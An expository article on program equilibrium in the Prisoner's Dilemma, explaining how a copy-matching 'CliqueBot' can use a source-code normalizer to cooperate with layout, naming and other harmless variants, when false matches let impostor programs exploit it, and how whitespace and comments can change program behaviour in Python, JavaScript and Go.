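# Normalizing source code so that self-comparing cooperative programs accept trivial variants

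## Cooperation between identical programs, and four ways programs can differ

A program game is a game in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program receives the other player's source code as input and outputs an action, and these actions determine the players' payoffs. Researchers in game theory and computer science have studied program games since the 1980s, mostly because these games allow stable cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts none. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. However, a single extra space in one of the two programs is enough to prevent cooperation. One solution is to convert both programs to a standard form before comparing them, which removes differences that don't matter. How well this works depends on the ways in which the two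 programs can differ, and on whether the conversion also removes differences that do matter.

### The copy-matching program

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who care only about their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone.

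Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defined program games in the form that later papers build on. It starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions for a machine to execute and a file that a machine can read and compare with other files. In Tennenholtz's example, two users of a shared computer must each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each is best off if only the other does, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each user gives the computer a program that makes the decision. If the programs can only output a fixed action, the dilemma remains. But a program can also read the other program's file and choose its action based on the contents.

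A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the moves are programs. Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit this:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two players' programs. DO(1,0) means "cooperate with probability 1", and DO(0,1) means "defect with probability 1". The comparison is purely syntactic, meaning it tests only whether the two texts contain the same characters.

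The proof that this is an equilibrium is very short. If both players submit the program, the texts are equal, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player now switches to some other program. The texts are no longer equal, so the program of the player who stayed defects. Against a defecting program the deviator gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and both are less than 3. Nothing in the argument depends on what the deviating program does or how clever it is, since the test looks only at its text. (Tennenholtz writes the four payoffs as letters, with c > a > d > b, and the step that does the work is d < a: mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation.)

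The programs have to finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops, but in a richer language the rules must require it. A player who submits a program with a syntax error gets a very bad payoff, so that nobody can gain by doing so. For an equilibrium, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, requires that every switch to another program make the switching player worse off, whereas Tennenholtz requires only that no switch make that player better off. A pair of copies meets both requirements, because any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least 2.

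Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against either of them. The copy-matching program makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one.

Tennenholtz also extended the result to any finite game with any number of players. Program equilibria can achieve every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others cannot prevent that player from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so the players could agree that one always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The program for this contains a table with each player's part in the agreement and, for each possible deviator, the harshest punishment available to the others. Everyone submits the same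 text, which uses the player's number to look up the right part. A mismatch between texts triggers the punishment. The theorem therefore relies on the same file comparison as the three-line program and shares any problems with it.

Others found the program before Tennenholtz. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), who each published an algorithm that always returns an answer, cooperates when it faces itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Those versions used a quine, a program that reconstructs its own source without reading it from anywhere, whereas Tennenholtz's language gives each program access to the files. Barasz and colleagues named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself, and the name has stuck. Caspar Oesterheld,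 who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that people had reinvented the setting perhaps three times after 1984 and that all the early papers arrived at the same program.

### How little it takes to break it

Later work has mostly treated CliqueBot as something to improve on, and gives various examples of differences that make it fail. Critch adds a comment to one of the two copies, and they defect against each other. Oesterheld, talking to Filan, adds a space. Barasz and colleagues imagine two CliqueBots that use different Gödel numberings, which are schemes for coding each program as a single number. The choice of scheme is largely arbitrary, but two programs that compare numbers from different schemes will not recognize each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based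 Program Equilibria*, imagine someone in another community who writes a slightly different version without knowing of the first. Oesterheld also describes two programmers who write the same rule differently, one as "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". In Critch's most extreme case, one program is in C++ and the other in Python.

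These examples pose very different problems for anyone who wants to repair CliqueBot, although they all make the same point about it and the literature tends to list them together. A compiler discards an extra space as soon as it starts to read the file, whereas a C++ program and a Python program may have hardly a line in common.

When two different versions of CliqueBot meet, each player gets 1. The pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could have had 3 by submitting a copy of the other's text. The players have the right incentives but failed to coordinate on a particular string of characters. Oesterheld grants in the interview that players can sometimes fix this by talking: one says "here is the program I want to submit, please submit the same". He doubts that this will work when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and the programs have more complicated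 jobs than playing one Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) calls the CliqueBot equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

If the test is loosened to check only part of a program, an opponent can pass it and do anything in the rest of its code, including defect. Filan once entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source. Many entries searched the opponent's text for a string that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan thought such hacks were better than nothing for programs too small to do real analysis. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which many entries also looked for particular words. The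 winner, as he remembered it, contained the words and defected anyway.

One could instead give CliqueBot a list of acceptable source codes. Barasz and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because somebody must decide in advance which programs to list and check that each would cooperate back. Their own program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of comparing texts. A middle course is to keep comparing programs but use a coarser standard than identity. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalized Howard's self-recognizing program in this way and called the result a kinship-recognizing program. It uses an equivalence relation that a computer can check to recognize similar programs, and it cooperates with them as well as with itself. Nakayama proved that such programs exist, but game theorists have said little about which relation to use. Oesterheld told Filan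 that "robustness" in this literature is an intuition with no formal definition, and that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found this strange.

### A running example

A small program makes the options easier to compare. Call it B:

```
def play(me, opp):
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The platform that runs the game calls `play` with two texts, the program's own source followed by the opponent's. It also supplies the function `norm` and the actions C and D. `norm` is a normalizer, a computable function that maps each program to a representative called its normal form, to which none of the normalizer's rules still applies. Two programs match when their normal forms are identical. B is a normalizing CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if the opponent matches it. If `norm` returns its input unchanged, B is plain CliqueBot.

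Here are seven ways in which another programmer might have written B.

- V1 adds a comment and some blank lines.
- V2 renames a parameter, so that `opp` becomes `other` throughout.
- V3 swaps the two sides of the test: `norm(me) == norm(opp)`.
- V4 adds an assignment that nothing uses, such as `x = 0`, above the test.
- V5 negates the test and exchanges the branches: if `norm(opp) != norm(me)`, return D, else return C.
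- V6 compares the two normal forms one character at a time in a loop, returns D at the first difference (or if the lengths differ), and returns C if it reaches the end.
- V7 is B in another programming language.

An impostor, X, looks like B except that it swaps the two outputs, returning D when the normal forms match and C when they do not.

Suppose two programmers agree on the idea of B but not on its wording, and each picks one of the eight versions (B and V1 to V7) at random. If `norm` does nothing, they cooperate only when they pick the same version, which happens one time in eight. Their expected payoff is 3 × 1/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 1.25, only slightly above the 1 they would get by defecting. With n equally likely wordings, the expected payoff is 1 + 2/n, so the benefit of CliqueBot shrinks quickly as the number of reasonable ways to write it grows.

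B and its seven variants are the same function of two texts, `me` and `opp`, since each returns C exactly when the two texts have the same normal form. In a game, though, `me` is always the program's own text. With a `norm` that does nothing, B and V5 each cooperate with a copy of themselves and defect against each other, so they act differently against the same opponent. Filan made this objection to Oesterheld about the pair of opposite wordings, arguing that ignoring syntax and looking only at behaviour does not make the two programs equivalent, because they behave differently. He wondered whether a recursive definition, starting from one simple program, might get around the problem.

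If a normalizing program's `norm` gives B and V5 the same normal form, the test has the same result in both programs against every opponent, so they behave identically. Their equivalence therefore depends partly on the normalizer used to detect it. For this reason, it makes sense to compare programs as functions of `me` and `opp`, before the platform fills in `me`. If two programs are the same function but have different normal forms, the normalizer misses the match and both programs defect.

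The impostor, X, shows the opposite error, a false match, in which two programs with the same normal form act differently. If `norm` does nothing, the texts of X and B differ, so B defects. X cooperates because its own test fails, so X gets 0 and B gets 5. If a faulty normalizer gives X and B the same normal form, both find a match, but B cooperates and X defects, so X gets 5 and B gets 0. A player facing B then gets 5 by submitting X and only 3 by submitting B, so the normalizer destroys the cooperative equilibrium it was meant to extend to more programs.

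### Clone types

Software engineers have spent decades classifying how pieces of code can resemble each other. Programmers often copy code, paste it elsewhere and adjust it. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, report estimates that 5 to 20 percent of a typical system consists of such duplicates, known as code clones. If one copy has a bug, the others probably have it too, so programmers want tools that find clones. The survey sorts clones into four types, the first three based on similar text and the fourth on similar function. The first three come from a taxonomy that Bellon and Koschke devised for comparing detection tools. Bellon and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known of those comparisons, testing six detectors on C and Java code.

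- Type 1: identical code, except for whitespace, layout and comments.
- Type 2: code with the same syntactic structure, in which identifiers (names), literals (values written out in the code, such as 1 or 0.5) and data types may also differ.
- Type 3: copied code with further changes, in which someone has altered, added or removed statements.
- Type 4: code that performs the same computation through different syntax.

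The types correspond loosely to the stages of a compiler, which clone detectors and normalizers also use. A token is the smallest unit of source code that a compiler recognizes, such as a name, a number or an operator. An abstract syntax tree is the nested structure that a parser builds from the tokens, without the layout. An intermediate representation is the compiler's internal form of a program, between source text and machine code.

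*Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques*, a 2008 follow-up paper by Roy and Cordy, makes the types more concrete. It starts from a short C-like function that computes the sum and product of the numbers from 1 to n and passes both running results to another function, `foo`, at every step. An imaginary programmer copies the function sixteen times and edits each copy. The three copies in scenario 1 differ from the original only in whitespace, comments or formatting. Scenario 2 has four copies: one with systematic renaming, one with unsystematic renaming, one with changed data types and literals, and one with larger expressions in place of simple parameters. The five copies in scenario 3 have small insertions or deletions within a line, whole lines added or removed, or lines rewritten. In the four copies in scenario 4, the programmer reorders declarations or statements, or replaces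 one control statement with another, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Roy and Cordy estimated how well each known technique would handle each copy from published descriptions, without running the tools, so the ratings are informed guesses and the list of edits is more useful here.

With these scenarios as a guide, the variants of B fall out as follows.

| Program | Nearest editing scenario | Clone type |
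|---|---|---|
| V1, comment and blank lines | 1: whitespace and comments | 1 |
| V2, renamed parameter | 2: systematic renaming | 2 |
| V3, swapped operands | 2, 3 or 4, depending on the reading | 2, 3 or 4 (contested) |
| V4, unused assignment | 3: inserted line | 3 |
| V5, negated test, exchanged branches | 3: rewritten lines, or 4: reordering | 3 or 4 (contested) |
| V6, character-by-character loop | 4: replaced control statement, and more | 4 |
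| V7, another language | none | 4, for want of a better place |
| X, exchanged outputs | 2: renaming | 2 |

V1, V2 and V4 are easy to classify. Roy and Cordy's survey illustrates type 3 by inserting the statement `e = 1;` into a fragment, which is almost exactly V4. One could make the minor objection that a single line is a large share of a program as short as B, and researchers disagree on how much a copy may change before it stops counting as a clone. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, call types 1 and 2 well defined and types 3 and 4 "fuzzy", partly because of this disagreement.

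V3 is hard to classify. It differs from B only in that `opp` and `me` have traded places, so the two programs are identical if names are ignored, which by the letter of the definition makes V3 a type 2 clone. The unsystematic renaming in scenario 2 similarly changes the call `foo(s, p)` to `foo(p, s)`. But nobody who swaps the operands of an equality test thinks of it as renaming. As a rewritten line, V3 would be type 3, and as a reordering that doesn't affect the result, it is closest to scenario 4. The last reading seems best here because it captures why the change is harmless. V3 acts like B because `==` is symmetric, regardless of the names, whereas the same swap around a minus sign would change the result.

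V5 is similarly hard to classify, but between types 3 and 4. Its statements are nearly the same as in B, with one operator changed and two lines exchanged, which suggests type 3, but they compute the same thing in a different arrangement, which suggests type 4. Roy and Cordy allow reordered statements in general to be classed as type 4 based on meaning or type 3 based on text. Svajlenko and Roy give reordered statements, and an if-else chain in place of a switch statement, as examples of type 4, but add that the two types are difficult to separate. Human judges have difficulty too. In an experiment that the 2007 survey cites, three experts disagreed about more than 60 percent of the clones that tools had found.

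V6 is type 4 on any reading. V7 is type 4 mainly because it does not fit the other types. "Identical except for layout" and "the same syntactic structure" make sense only within one language, and none of the sixteen edited copies changes language. Type 4 is defined only by the computation, so V7 fits there.

The last entry in the table, X, is the awkward one because it is a type 2 clone of B. It has the same structure, with only the names C and D swapped. If the platform wrote the actions as the strings "C" and "D", they would be literals, which can also differ between type 2 clones. The survey describes a stricter class within type 2, the parameterized clone, in which the renaming must be consistent. In one of its examples, a fragment that compares `a` with `b` and then increments `b` matches one that compares `i` with `j` and increments `j`, but not one that increments `i`. X passes even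 this stricter test because it replaces C with D and D with C everywhere. To exclude X, a normalizer has to treat C and D as names fixed by the platform.

Like X, other type 2 clones can behave differently from their originals, and some of the standard examples do. In the survey's main example of type 2, the original adds 1 to a variable and the clone adds 5. In the 2008 paper, the original sums the numbers, while the copy with larger expressions sums their squares. Svajlenko and Roy state that two type 2 clones may share a structure but differ in meaning. Even in scenario 4, some copies behave differently from the original. One calls `foo` before updating the product, so `foo` receives an out-of-date value. The copy with the `while` loop, as printed, starts counting from 0 instead of 1, so its product is 0 at every step. The clone types measure how much an edit changes the text, which is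 a poor guide to how much it changes the behaviour. For example, V5 contains every change that X does plus a negated test, so its text is further from B's, but V5 behaves like B and X does the opposite.

This looseness is reasonable for people who use clone detectors. A maintainer looking for copies of a bug wants to see the copy in which somebody changed a 1 to a 5, since the bug may well be there too, and a false alarm takes only a minute to read. But a player who submits B cannot check a match before it counts, and loses the entire payoff if the match is false.

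## What a normalizer must guarantee for cooperation to be an equilibrium

The idea of normalizing CliqueBot's comparison goes back at least to 2013, when programmers discussed a planned Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which Scheme programs could read each other's source. One of them posted CliqueBot, and another advised comparing only what affects a program's behavior, so that two programs would count as equal even if they named their variables differently. The adviser knew that no algorithm can recognize every such pair, and expected a practical version to reject some equivalent programs for being too complex or too clever. Elsewhere in the discussion, somebody proposed a cruder test, which was to cooperate with any program whose first 117 characters matched one's own. Someone replied that an opponent could copy those characters and change their effect later in the program, for instance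 by redefining TRUE as FALSE.

Both proposals amount to normalizers. One discards variable names and other details that don't affect what a program does, and the other discards everything after the 117th character. A player can safely submit B if it uses a careful version of the first normalizer, but not if it uses the second. A fairly simple condition distinguishes the two.

### Sorting programs into classes

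A normalizer N gives every program p a normal form N(p). This sorts programs into classes, with p and q in the same class when N(p) = N(q). Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, call the relation of being in the same class the kernel of N. It is an equivalence relation whatever N does, because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. A normalizing CliqueBot cooperates with programs in its own class and defects against all others. Plain CliqueBot is the special case in which every class has one member.

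For example, one can check whether two lists contain the same numbers by sorting both and comparing the results. The sorted list is a canonical form for the relation "contains the same numbers", since all lists with the same numbers share it. Fortnow and Grochow treat "normal form" and "canonical form" as synonyms, but here a normal form is whatever a normalizer outputs, and it may not be canonical for the relation its designer had in mind. Fortnow and Grochow also discuss functions whose output is a different kind of object from the input, such as the polynomial that identifies graphs with the same eigenvalues. N could likewise return a tree or a number instead of a program, because B only compares two outputs and never runs them.

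Without a time limit, comparing normal forms can recognize any equivalence between programs that a test looking at both texts together could decide. Fortnow and Grochow credit Blass and Gurevich with the observation that every equivalence relation a computer can decide has a canonical form it can compute. The computer goes through all programs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, and returns the first one equivalent to the input. Nakayama's kinship-recognizing program, which uses any such relation, therefore cooperates with no wider a range of programs than a normalizing CliqueBot could. With a time limit, normal forms may be more restrictive, since Fortnow and Grochow give evidence that some relations are quick to test pair by pair but have no normal form that is quick to compute.

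A normalizer should also be idempotent, which means that normalizing a second time changes nothing: N(N(p)) = N(p). One that applies its rules until none applies any more has this property automatically, but a single pass may not. Suppose a pass replaces each pair of adjacent spaces with one space. It turns four spaces into two, and two into one, so a program with four spaces after a comma doesn't match the same program with two. Repeating the pass reduces both to one space and they match. (Whether rules applied in a different order reach the same result is a separate problem, confluence, which matters most for syntax trees.)

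The equilibrium does not depend on idempotence, because a normalizer sorts programs into classes with or without it. When normal forms are themselves programs, idempotence ensures that each program matches its own normal form, so a player can publish the normal form for others to copy. Idempotence does not make a normalizer safe. Cutting every text down to its first 117 characters is idempotent, but programs that share those characters can behave differently.

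### The equilibrium condition

If all programs are deterministic and always finish with C or D, (B, B) is a program equilibrium if and only if every program with B's normal form cooperates with B. This condition and its proof extend Tennenholtz's argument for plain CliqueBot and do not come from a published paper.

If both players submit B, the normal forms are equal, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Now let one player switch to some other program q while the other stays with B. The payoff to the player who switched depends on q's class and q's action:

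| Class of q | B's action | Payoff if q cooperates | Payoff if q defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from B's | D | 0 | 1 |
| Same as B's | C | 3 | 5 |

When q is outside B's class, a player can't gain by switching to q, which earns at most 1. When q is inside the class, B cooperates, so q earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. So if every program in the class cooperates with B, no player gains by switching, but if even one defects, a player gains 2 by submitting it. The first case is Tennenholtz's argument. His proof doesn't need the second because its class contains only one program.

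The same argument works for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. In Tennenholtz's notation, a program outside the class earns at most d, which is less than a, while a program inside earns a or c, and c is greater than a. The argument also covers opponents that randomize. A program in B's class that cooperates with probability p earns 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p, which exceeds 3 unless p is 1. Every program in the class must therefore cooperate with certainty.

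Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. A program that cooperates with its own copy is unexploitable exactly when the two form an equilibrium, because a player can earn more than 3 only by defecting against a cooperator. The normalizer determines which programs are in B's class, and a player has to look for exploiters only there. It could group unrelated programs together without harming (B, B), as long as none of them landed in that class.

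The condition is weaker than a ban on false matches. If a normalizer put CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, in the same class as B, the match would be false, because B defects against outsiders and CooperateBot does not. (B, B) would still be an equilibrium, since CooperateBot cooperates with B and nobody gains by switching to it. But (B, CooperateBot) would not be one, because the player facing CooperateBot could get 5 by defecting. A designer who doesn't know which programs people will submit has good reason to avoid all false matches.

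B's class may contain infinitely many programs, so a player can't check them one at a time, but can check the normalizer's rules. Suppose each rule, whenever it applies, leaves a program the same function of `me` and `opp`. Then every program is the same function as its normal form. Any program q with B's normal form is therefore the same function as B, so it returns C when the two texts it receives have equal normal forms, as they do when q meets B. A player can thus establish that every program in the class cooperates with B by checking a finite list of rules. Each rule must be safe for every program to which it applies, because removing a comment, for example, changes nothing in B but may change a program that inspects its own raw text.

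In a strict equilibrium, every switch leaves the player worse off. (B, B) is no longer strict once the class has a second member that cooperates, because a player who switches from B to V1 still earns 3. This seems a minor drawback, since the normalizer is meant to treat B and V1 alike.

The other qualification concerns programs that don't finish. In the 2013 tournament, a program that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds got the payoff it would have had by cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff it would have had against a defector. Under that rule, a program in B's class gains nothing by stalling, since it still gets 3, but it leaves B with 0. Equilibrium doesn't protect B from a program that does this out of spite, because it only rules out deviations that raise the deviator's own payoff. Renaming variables could be enough to cause such a failure. *When Are Two Algorithms the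 Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) calls renaming perhaps the archetype of a trivial change, but gives the example of an identifier as long as *War and Peace*, which would crash a real compiler.

### What the two errors cost

A missed match leaves each player with 1 instead of 3, which is no worse than if both had submitted DefectBot, the program that always defects. Missed matches also don't stop (B, B) from being an equilibrium. Two plain CliqueBots are in equilibrium even though CliqueBot misses every match except with exact copies.

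A false match can do more harm than a missed one. Let Y be B with `return D` in both branches. If the normalizer gives Y and B the same normal form, B cooperates and Y defects. The player who submitted Y gets 5, and the player who submitted B gets 0, which is 3 less than with a true match and 1 less than with no match.

Suppose a proposed rule would add to B's class a group of programs that B currently rejects, of which a share h are honest variants and the rest are copies of Y. Without the rule, B earns 1 against each of them. With it, B earns 3 against each honest variant and 0 against each copy of Y, for an average of 3h. On these numbers alone, the rule raises B's average payoff whenever h is above one third, so B could apparently tolerate a group in which almost two thirds of the programs were copies of Y.

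This calculation wrongly treats h as fixed. People choose their programs knowing which normalizer the platform uses, and against B an honest variant earns 3 while Y earns 5. Players who notice will switch to Y, and h will fall. One exploitable program in the class is enough for this to happen, even if nobody has written it yet. Missed matches are accidents that depend on people's habits, but opponents can cause false matches deliberately and gain by it. The normalizer should therefore leave out any rule that isn't clearly safe.

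Clone detectors can discard differences that `norm` must keep. *Index-Based Type-3 Clone Detection* (Tronicek, 2026) presents DrDupLex3, a Java clone detector that translates the statement `b = a + 1` into the token sequence `ID = ID + INT`. If `norm` treated B this way, `return C` and `return D` would both become a return keyword followed by `ID`, and B's class would include Y and the original impostor, X. The detector also has an option that counts `return 1` and `return -1` as a type 2 clone, which would equate cooperation with defection on a platform that used those values for the two moves. Tronicek reports that the tool produced no false positives, but a match between similar pieces of code counts as correct even if the programs do opposite things.

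### How much coordination a normalizer buys

When two players agree on B but write it independently, the benefit of normalizing depends on how many possible texts there are and how many of them `norm` maps to the same output. Suppose each player picks one of 4 layouts, one of 5 naming schemes and one of 2 operand orders, independently and with equal probability. There are 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 possible texts. If there are no false matches, a player gets 3 when the programs match and 1 when they don't, so the expected payoff is 1 plus twice the chance of a match.

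| Differences that `norm` absorbs | Classes | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1/40 | 1.05 |
| Layout | 10 | 1/10 | 1.20 |
| Layout and names | 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Layout, names and operand order | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

Stripping layout removes a factor of four but adds only 0.15 to the payoff, while ordering the operands removes a factor of two and adds 1. The operand rule adds more because it is applied later. Applied first, to the raw texts, it would raise the chance of a match only from 1/40 to 1/20 and the payoff by 0.05. Two programs match only if they agree in every respect that the normalizer leaves alone, so removing one difference adds little while others remain. A normalizer that handles most kinds of variation but not all may therefore raise the payoff only slightly.

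People do not really choose their wordings with equal probability. In general, if a player's program falls in class i with probability qᵢ, and both players draw from the same distribution, the chance of a match is the sum of the squared class probabilities:

P(match) = q₁² + q₂² + … + qₖ²

The expected payoff is 1 + 2P(match), or d + (a − d)P(match) in Tennenholtz's notation. Shared conventions raise P(match) even without a normalizer. If 70 percent of programmers use one layout and 10 percent use each of three others, two randomly chosen programmers use the same layout with probability 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, compared with 0.25 when all four are equally common.

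By the same formula, a new rule that merges classes i and j raises the chance of a match by 2qᵢqⱼ and the expected payoff by 4qᵢqⱼ. Merging two styles that each account for 30 percent of programs adds 0.36 to the payoff, while merging two that each account for 2 percent adds 0.0016. The safest way to build a normalizer is therefore to start with a few common differences and ignore the rare ones, since handling each rare one requires its own safety argument and adds almost nothing to the payoff.

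If the players come from communities with different habits, the chance of a match is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ instead of the sum of squares, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of class i in the two communities. This sum can be zero even when everyone within each community writes the same program, for instance if one community writes `norm(opp) == norm(me)` and the other writes `norm(me) == norm(opp)`. In that case, a normalizer rule that puts the operands in a fixed order raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3.

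### Why a similarity threshold will not do

Normal forms suit differences of types 1 and 2, which a detector can remove before testing for identity. For type 3 clones, where someone has added, removed or changed statements, detectors usually measure how similar two fragments are and accept the pair if the score passes a threshold. According to *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), BigCloneBench, a large benchmark of code clones, classes pairs as "very strongly" type 3 if they share at least 90 percent of their lines or tokens after normalization, "strongly" type 3 if they share above 70 percent and "moderately" type 3 if they share above 50 percent. Tronicek's detector counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one fragment into the other, and accepts the pair if the count is no higher than a chosen maximum, such as 3.

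A test of this kind would let B tolerate a stray line or two, but no normalizer can reproduce it. Suppose the test accepts programs that differ by at most one line, and is applied to three programs: B, B with the unused line `x = 0`, and B with the unused lines `x = 0` and `y = 0`. The first program matches the second, and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by two lines and don't match. If a normalizer produced these results, the first two programs would have the same normal form, and so would the last two. All three normal forms would then be equal, so the first and third programs would have to match. Zibran and Roy (2012) make the same point about clones in *The Road to Software Clone Management*, where they say the relation is transitive for types 1 and 2 but may not be for type 3.

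If the first and third programs count as a match because the second connects them, then every chain of small edits must count too, and such chains can connect any two programs. Blass and colleagues give an example involving quicksort, a sorting method that begins by choosing one element as a pivot. A common version uses the median of three elements. Using slightly more elements seems like the same algorithm, and so does each further small increase, until the pivot is the median of the entire list, which is practically as hard to find as sorting the list. They conclude that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because the answer depends on the purpose. A player in a program game is better placed than their argument might suggest, because its purpose is fixed. It needs to know whether the opponent will cooperate. But the player still has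 to draw a sharp line somewhere, and the size of each edit doesn't show where.

A threshold also fails the equilibrium condition more directly. The only fact about normal forms that the proof uses is that B cooperates with the programs its test accepts, so every program accepted by a threshold test must also cooperate with B. B has 25 tokens, excluding layout. Y differs from B in one token and X in two, so they agree with B on 96 and 92 percent of tokens. V5, the honest variant with a negated test and exchanged branches, differs in three and agrees on 88 percent. A threshold of 90 percent would accept both impostors and reject V5. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) criticizes the use of text similarity to check decompilers, which translate low-level code back into a higher-level language, for the same two errors: equivalent programs can get low scores, and a slight edit can change a program's meaning while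 leaving its score high.

Some similarity measures are not symmetric. Tronicek mentions that the measure used by the detector CCAligner depends on the order of the two fragments. Suppose each player's program measured the share of its own lines that appear in the opponent's text. If all the lines of a short program appeared in a much longer one, the short program would cooperate, but the longer one would defect because few of its own lines appear in the short one. BigCloneBench avoids this by taking the smaller of the two shares. A common normalizer prevents the problem because both programs compare the same two normal forms.

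### The objection to lists and schemas

Barasz and colleagues' objection to a list of acceptable source codes also applies to a schema that describes them. They call the resulting cooperation brittle and opaque, and complain that it takes "a predefined circle of mutual cooperators as given", with all the relevant reasoning done outside the program. A normalizer is such a schema because it describes a set of acceptable programs. Somebody chooses that description before the game begins.

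A normalizer is less opaque than a list. A list gives no reason for including a program, so a reader has to check every entry. A normalizer consists of rules, and once someone has shown that a rule never changes what a program does, they have vetted every program it applies to, including those not yet written. The reasoning still happens outside the program, as Barasz and colleagues complained, but only once for each rule instead of once for each opponent.

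Normalization only partly answers the objection that self-comparing programs are brittle. With a good normalizer, B cooperates despite extra spaces and renamed variables, which are the accidental differences most likely to arise when two people write programs from the same idea. But like CliqueBot, B still defects over a single difference that the normalizer's rules don't cover, however harmless.

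The complaint about the predefined circle still holds. If B cooperated with FairBot, the proof-searching program of Barasz and colleagues, FairBot could find a proof of this and cooperate in return, and both players would get 3. But FairBot's text looks nothing like B's, so B defects, FairBot finds no proof, and each player gets 1. Even an ideal normalizer that recognized every pair of programs with the same behaviour would put B and FairBot in different classes, because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and B does not. The equilibrium condition would allow FairBot into B's class, since FairBot would cooperate with B once admitted. However, someone would have to add it by hand, and the normalizer would then contain a list.

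## Whitespace, comments and layout

The easiest differences for a normalizer to remove are those of layout, the only differences between type 1 clones. In the running example, V1 differs from B in this way. It might look like this:

```
# Cooperate with programs that match this one.

def play(me, opp):
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return C

    else:
        return D
```

### Comparing tokens

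Before an interpreter runs a program, a component called the lexer splits the text into tokens. B has 25 visible tokens, such as `def`, `play`, `(` and `==`. In Python, layout produces tokens too. The lexer adds a NEWLINE token at the end of each of B's five lines, an INDENT token at each of the three places where the indentation increases, and a DEDENT token at each of the three where it decreases, which brings the total to 36.

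V1 contains the same 36 tokens as B, in the same order. Python's `tokenize` module, a lexer that programs can call, returns four more: one for the comment and three for the ends of lines without code. The normalizer drops these four. It must also drop each token's line and column numbers, since V1's code starts two lines lower than B's. Finally, it must drop the spaces recorded with each INDENT token, since another programmer may indent by two spaces instead of four. The remaining list of tokens is the normal form.

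A list of tokens distinguishes `if not x:`, which tests whether `x` is false, from `if notx:`, which tests a variable called `notx`. Deleting all the spaces and comparing what is left would be simpler but unsafe, because both lines would become `ifnotx:`.

Token comparison also rejects some variants that many programmers would say differ only in layout. If `return C` is on the same line as its test, the lexer produces no INDENT or DEDENT token for it, so the token lists differ. Unnecessary parentheses around the test add two tokens. These variants have the same syntax tree as B, so a normalizer has to compare trees to match them.

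If two programmers each pick one of the eight versions of B at random, token comparison raises their expected payoff only from 1.25 to about 1.31, because B and V1 are the only two distinct versions that it treats as equal.

### Layout that changes what a program does

In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to an `if`. Here is another honest version of B:

```
def play(me, opp):
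    move = C
    if norm(opp) != norm(me):
        x = 0
        move = D
    return move
```

If somebody moves `move = D` four spaces to the left, it no longer depends on the test, and the program always defects. A normalizer that deleted indentation would wrongly match the two versions. The INDENT and DEDENT tokens prevent this.

JavaScript ignores indentation, but line breaks can matter. `return C;` on one line returns C. With a line break after `return`, JavaScript inserts a semicolon there, and the function returns `undefined`. JavaScript also treats a comment that contains a line break as a line break, so a normalizer for JavaScript can't simply delete every comment.

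Comments in Go can change what a program does. If a Go file has the line `import "C"`, the Go tools compile the comment directly above it as C code, so two programs that differ only in that comment could play different moves. Other Go comments are instructions to the compiler, for example to leave a file out of the program or to load another file's contents into a variable.

Python has a milder case. A comment such as `# coding: latin-1` in the first two lines of a file specifies how to turn the file's bytes into characters. One of the permitted encodings, UTF-7, can write a line break as `+AAo-`, so what looks like a single comment may decode to a comment followed by a live statement. The platform can avoid this by decoding every file itself in the same way and passing the resulting characters to both `norm` and the interpreter.

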